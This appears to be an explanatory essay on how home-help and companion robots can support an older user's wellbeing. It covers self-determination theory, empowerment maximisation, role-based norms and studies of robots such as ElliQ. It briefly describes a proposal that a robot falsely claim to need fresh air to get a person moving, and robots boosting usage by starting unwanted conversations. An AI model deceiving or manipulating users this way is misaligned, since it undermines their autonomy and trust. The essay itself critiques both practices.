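The theory separates needs from desires. People may desire money or status without needing them for psychological health, but they need competence even if they don't particularly want it. Ruth may therefore suffer from a lack of challenge even if she doesn't want one.

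Autonomy in this sense is different from independence, because Ruth can freely choose to depend on a robot, as she might on a friend. According to the theory, frustrating any one need harms wellbeing, even when another is met. A robot that strengthened her legs by withholding tea would support her competence at the expense of her autonomy.

Her reasons for walking also matter. She might walk because the robot won't bring the tea, because she would feel guilty if she didn't, or because she wants to keep using the stairs. She could take the same number of steps in each case, but the theory predicts that the more the reason is her own, the more walking will benefit her wellbeing.

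Designers can use the METUX model (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience) to turn these needs into design choices. It covers them in six "spheres", from the decision to adopt a technology to its effect on society. Janssen and Schadenberg use the four that concern life with a robot. The right-hand column applies their suggestions to Ruth.

| Sphere | What designers examine | Choices for Ruth's robot |
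|---|---|---|
| Interface | Whether dealing with the robot meets her needs | She can speak or use a screen; the robot avoids "should" and "must" |
| Task | Whether the robot's particular activities do | She decides what it fetches and when; it explains why it suggests a walk |
| Behaviour | Whether walking itself does, even without the robot | She picks the route; the distance suits her strength; a neighbour could join her |
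| Life | Whether her life as a whole goes better | Someone checks that she doesn't rely on the robot more than she wants to, or see less of her friends |

A robot can do well in one sphere and badly in another. A robot that fetches everything for Ruth might be pleasant and easy to use but gradually leave her less capable. Janssen and Schadenberg similarly warn that if a robot suggests healthy meals to people with diabetes, they may never learn to choose such meals themselves.

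Janssen and Schadenberg proposed the framework but did not test it on a robot. It also gives designers no way to decide how much autonomy Ruth should give up for a given gain in competence. Physical health isn't one of the three needs, so her leg strength counts only as far as it affects them.

Klier and Lugrin (2025), in *Designing for flourishing*, combine the three needs with a model that divides wellbeing into positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. They suggest that a robot might get an older person to air a room by claiming to need fresh air and asking the person to open a window. The person may then find meaning in caring for the robot. This might well get Ruth out of her chair, but if she believed the robot needed air, she would be acting on a false reason, which is a poor way to support her autonomy.

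### Keeping her options open

A robot might avoid having to decide what Ruth wants or what is good for her by increasing what she is able to do. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, built assistants that do this by raising a person's empowerment, or influence over what happens, which they define like this:

```
E(s) = maximum over p(A) of I(A; S_T | s)
I(A; S_T | s) = H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s)
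```

Here s is the present state, A is a sequence of the person's actions, and S_T is the state after T steps. H measures uncertainty, so I is how much knowing the person's actions reduces uncertainty about the final state. The maximum is over p(A), the possible ways of choosing among action sequences.

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. If Ruth can get to eight places in her flat, her empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If boxes in the hall leave her only two places, it falls to 1 bit, so the robot has a reason to move the boxes. Du and colleagues use a similar example, in which a robot could clear a blocked hallway or carry the person down it. A robot using their method is meant to clear the hallway so that the person can walk down it.

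They compared this with goal inference in a simulation where four blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid. When the goal-inferring assistant had a list of two possible goals, one of them correct, it succeeded in all 100 trials. When the true goal was missing from its list, it succeeded in only 55, because it sometimes put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside the block and gave no further clues. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 with the goal-inferring assistant when one of its two listed goals was correct.

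For Ruth, the result would depend on how engineers set up the calculation. If they count a spoken request as one of her actions, a robot that fetches everything gives her a great deal of control over the next minute. Over a year, stronger legs might give her more control, because she could climb stairs, take the bus and visit her sister. Engineers choose the time period, T, but exact methods of calculating empowerment don't scale to long periods.

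*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) adapts the idea to AI coding assistants. The assistant learns to fill in text that a language model can easily predict, which leaves people free to make the important design decisions. The same division of labour would be bad for Ruth, because walking to the kettle is among the most predictable things she does and it keeps her strong.

Maximising options can also conflict with what people value. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a family whose decision to have a child leaves them with far fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that protected their options might obstruct that decision. Similarly, Ruth might want to give up her flat and move into her sister's spare room, where she would have less space and fewer choices about her day, but also company. Giving her more options could also leave someone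 else with fewer, as with the bystanders in Yang and colleagues' simulations.

### Norms that fit the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their social role. They argue that people form preferences from values and reasons, revise them, and hold different ones in different situations, so preferences are useful evidence about how to help someone but a poor ultimate goal. An instruction to do what is morally right is too abstract to put into practice, whereas people already have some idea of what makes a good assistant.

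The right behaviour therefore depends on the job. A waiter should bring customers their coffee even if fetching it would be good exercise for them, whereas a physiotherapist should help patients walk across the room instead of carrying them. Matching the user's preferences can be enough for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people can easily weigh price against quality, but a robot that helps Ruth all day for years needs broader norms.

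On this account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what a person wants. Ruth may want her evening tea brought to her but prefer to make her own breakfast. The assistant also accepts that some choices are hard. There may be no correct way to weigh comfort tonight against strength next year, so it should help Ruth understand the choice and leave it to her.

It also respects her values, which can take priority over an immediate request. If she has said that living alone matters most to her, the robot could mention this when she asks it to bring her tea for the tenth time that day. It should leave her free to change her values and should not manipulate her. Finally, it respects other people, so it might refuse to help her harm someone.

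The phrase "can take priority" might justify either a reminder or a refusal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say an assistant should respect autonomy, so a reminder seems the better reading. A home helper would then tell Ruth what is at stake, offer to walk with her, and fetch the tea if she still wants it. If she asks it to stop raising the subject, it should stop unless something important changes, such as new advice from her physiotherapist.

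Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms. For home-help robots, that would include older people, carers and makers. But these groups have different interests. Relatives may put safety first, and makers may want people to use the robot more. Even an agreed standard could suit Ruth badly, so she should be able to adjust it.

### Do companion robots improve wellbeing?

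Most evidence on robots and wellbeing concerns robots that keep people company or take part in therapy, rather than robots that fetch things. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised studies with 2,476 participants, who ranged from older people with dementia to children with autism. They could combine data from 20 of the studies. The table gives some of the results as Hedges' g, the difference between the robot group and the comparison group in standard deviations. A positive number means the robot group did better, and 0.2 is a small effect.

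| Outcome | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 5 | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 |
| Depression | 7 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 |
| Agitation | 4 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 |
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 |

Only the effect on neuropsychiatric symptoms was statistically significant. When Kim and Jeon recalculated it six times, leaving out one study each time, it lost significance in five. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low for this outcome and very low for the others. The wide intervals are compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or none. The seven outcomes they combined included neither loneliness nor physical activity, which matters most for Ruth's legs.

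Other studies of robots' effects on loneliness and depression have had mixed results. *Effects of Social Care Robots on Depression and Psychosocial Well-being*, a review of 24 studies, reports short-term reductions in depressive symptoms. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which loneliness, isolation and depression improved significantly more among the half who had a care robot. But in *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults’ Acceptance of Robot Companions*, Rebola and Malle (2021) followed 19 older people with a robotic pet for six months and found no fall in loneliness or depression. Both were low to begin with, so there was little to improve.

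Much larger benefits appear in reports on ElliQ, a tabletop robot made by Intuition Robotics that starts conversations with older people. In *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) report a survey of people who had used it for at least 30 days. Of the 278 people approached, 173 answered. Of those, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot, and 74% said their quality of life was better or very much better.

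Several features of the survey could have inflated its results. It had no control group and left out people who gave up on the robot within a month. Those who answered had used the robot on more days than those who didn't. If none of those who didn't answer felt less lonely, the share of users who did would drop from 80% to about 50%. ElliQ itself asked the questions, and some people may have found it awkward to tell a companion that it wasn't helping. Staff of Intuition Robotics, ElliQ's maker, also co-wrote the paper.

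The New York State Office for the Aging gave ElliQ to older people free of charge. ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) repeats the claim by the office and the company of a "95% reduction in loneliness" in a pilot with more than 800 people. According to Broadbent and colleagues, the figure is based on 107 of them, some of whom were also in the other survey. It may mean that 95% of these people felt at least somewhat less lonely, which is a much weaker result than loneliness almost disappearing.

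A randomised trial could separate the robot's effect from that of other changes in people's lives. Veeva's *Effects of a proactive social robot for older adults in reducing loneliness* describes a planned trial with a waiting-list group for comparison. In 2024, Broadbent and colleagues still said such trials were needed.

### When use stands in for wellbeing

Reports on the companion robot ElliQ often put usage figures next to wellbeing figures. Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that New York users interact with the robot 41 times a day on average, or about once every 23 minutes over a 16-hour day, and that 88% say it has made a positive difference. i24NEWS's *AI companion robot offers new approach to rising global loneliness* gives 45 interactions a day, with 97% feeling less lonely according to the developers. People may use the robot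 this often because it helps them or because they have nobody else to talk to.

Broadbent and colleagues say that "trust" in ElliQ can be classified by how often, how consistently, in how many ways and how deeply someone interacts with it. A robot could raise that measure by starting more conversations, whether or not people wanted them. ElliQ's prompts surprised or annoyed some users. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found such behaviour intrusive, patronising or a threat to their independence.

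The invented figures below show how usage could mislead the maker of Ruth's robot:

| After six months | Robot fetches everything | Robot encourages walking |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions per day | 40 | 15 |
| Ruth's satisfaction with the robot | 9 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| Time to stand up and walk three metres | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |

A company that tracked only the measures in the first two rows would choose the robot that left Ruth weaker. It might even count her as a lost customer if she no longer needed encouragement, which would be the best outcome.

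Usage can still be informative, since a robot can't help someone who never uses it. For a lonely person, a good conversation may be a benefit in itself. In Klier and Lugrin's model, engagement has a different meaning. It is an element of wellbeing, which people can have while gardening or reading without a robot. But frequent use of a robot doesn't reliably lead to better results. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study that sorted users of the Hyodol doll into three groups by how they engaged with it. Loneliness and depression fell slightly in some groups, but not significantly.

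Sandra Cota, a 79-year-old ElliQ user in the Bronx, told Origo that she is lonely most of the time. Her daughter thinks she should go out and make friends, but Cota doesn't know how to begin. She finds the robot comforting and says it is like having a real person there. It might give her the confidence to meet people, or make her evenings pleasant enough that she stops trying. The number of conversations she has with it would be about the same either way, so researchers would have to ask how often she sees other people and whether she would like to see them more.

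ElliQ's developers have considered this risk. In *Building a companion*, Berlinger et al. (2026) analysed the team's documents and found principles that include supporting users' own goals and relationships and preventing overdependence. Usage figures alone can't show whether the robot follows these principles.

People outside the industry have asked whose interests such robots serve. *Who Owns The Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) describes three workshops on robots that coach people in wellbeing. The 22 participants included visitors to a science festival, women in computer science, and researchers in the history and philosophy of science. Most watched a video of a robot, while the festival visitors tried one briefly. The workshops therefore provide evidence of people's concerns about these robots but not of the robots' effects.

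Axelsson and colleagues drew four questions from the participants' concerns: whether the robot is safe, who it is built for and with, who owns it and its data, and why it should be a robot at all. One participant asked how users could know that the robot "has their best interests at heart". Some said they would feel watched by a robot provided by their employer, and feared having to "perform a type of wellness" for it. They seemed more willing to trust one from a healthcare provider.

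Who owns the robot could also matter to Ruth. If her health insurer supplied it, its advice to walk might be sound and also save the insurer money. She would have good reason to ask who had chosen the advice, who could see how often she ignored it, and whether she could be penalized for ignoring it.
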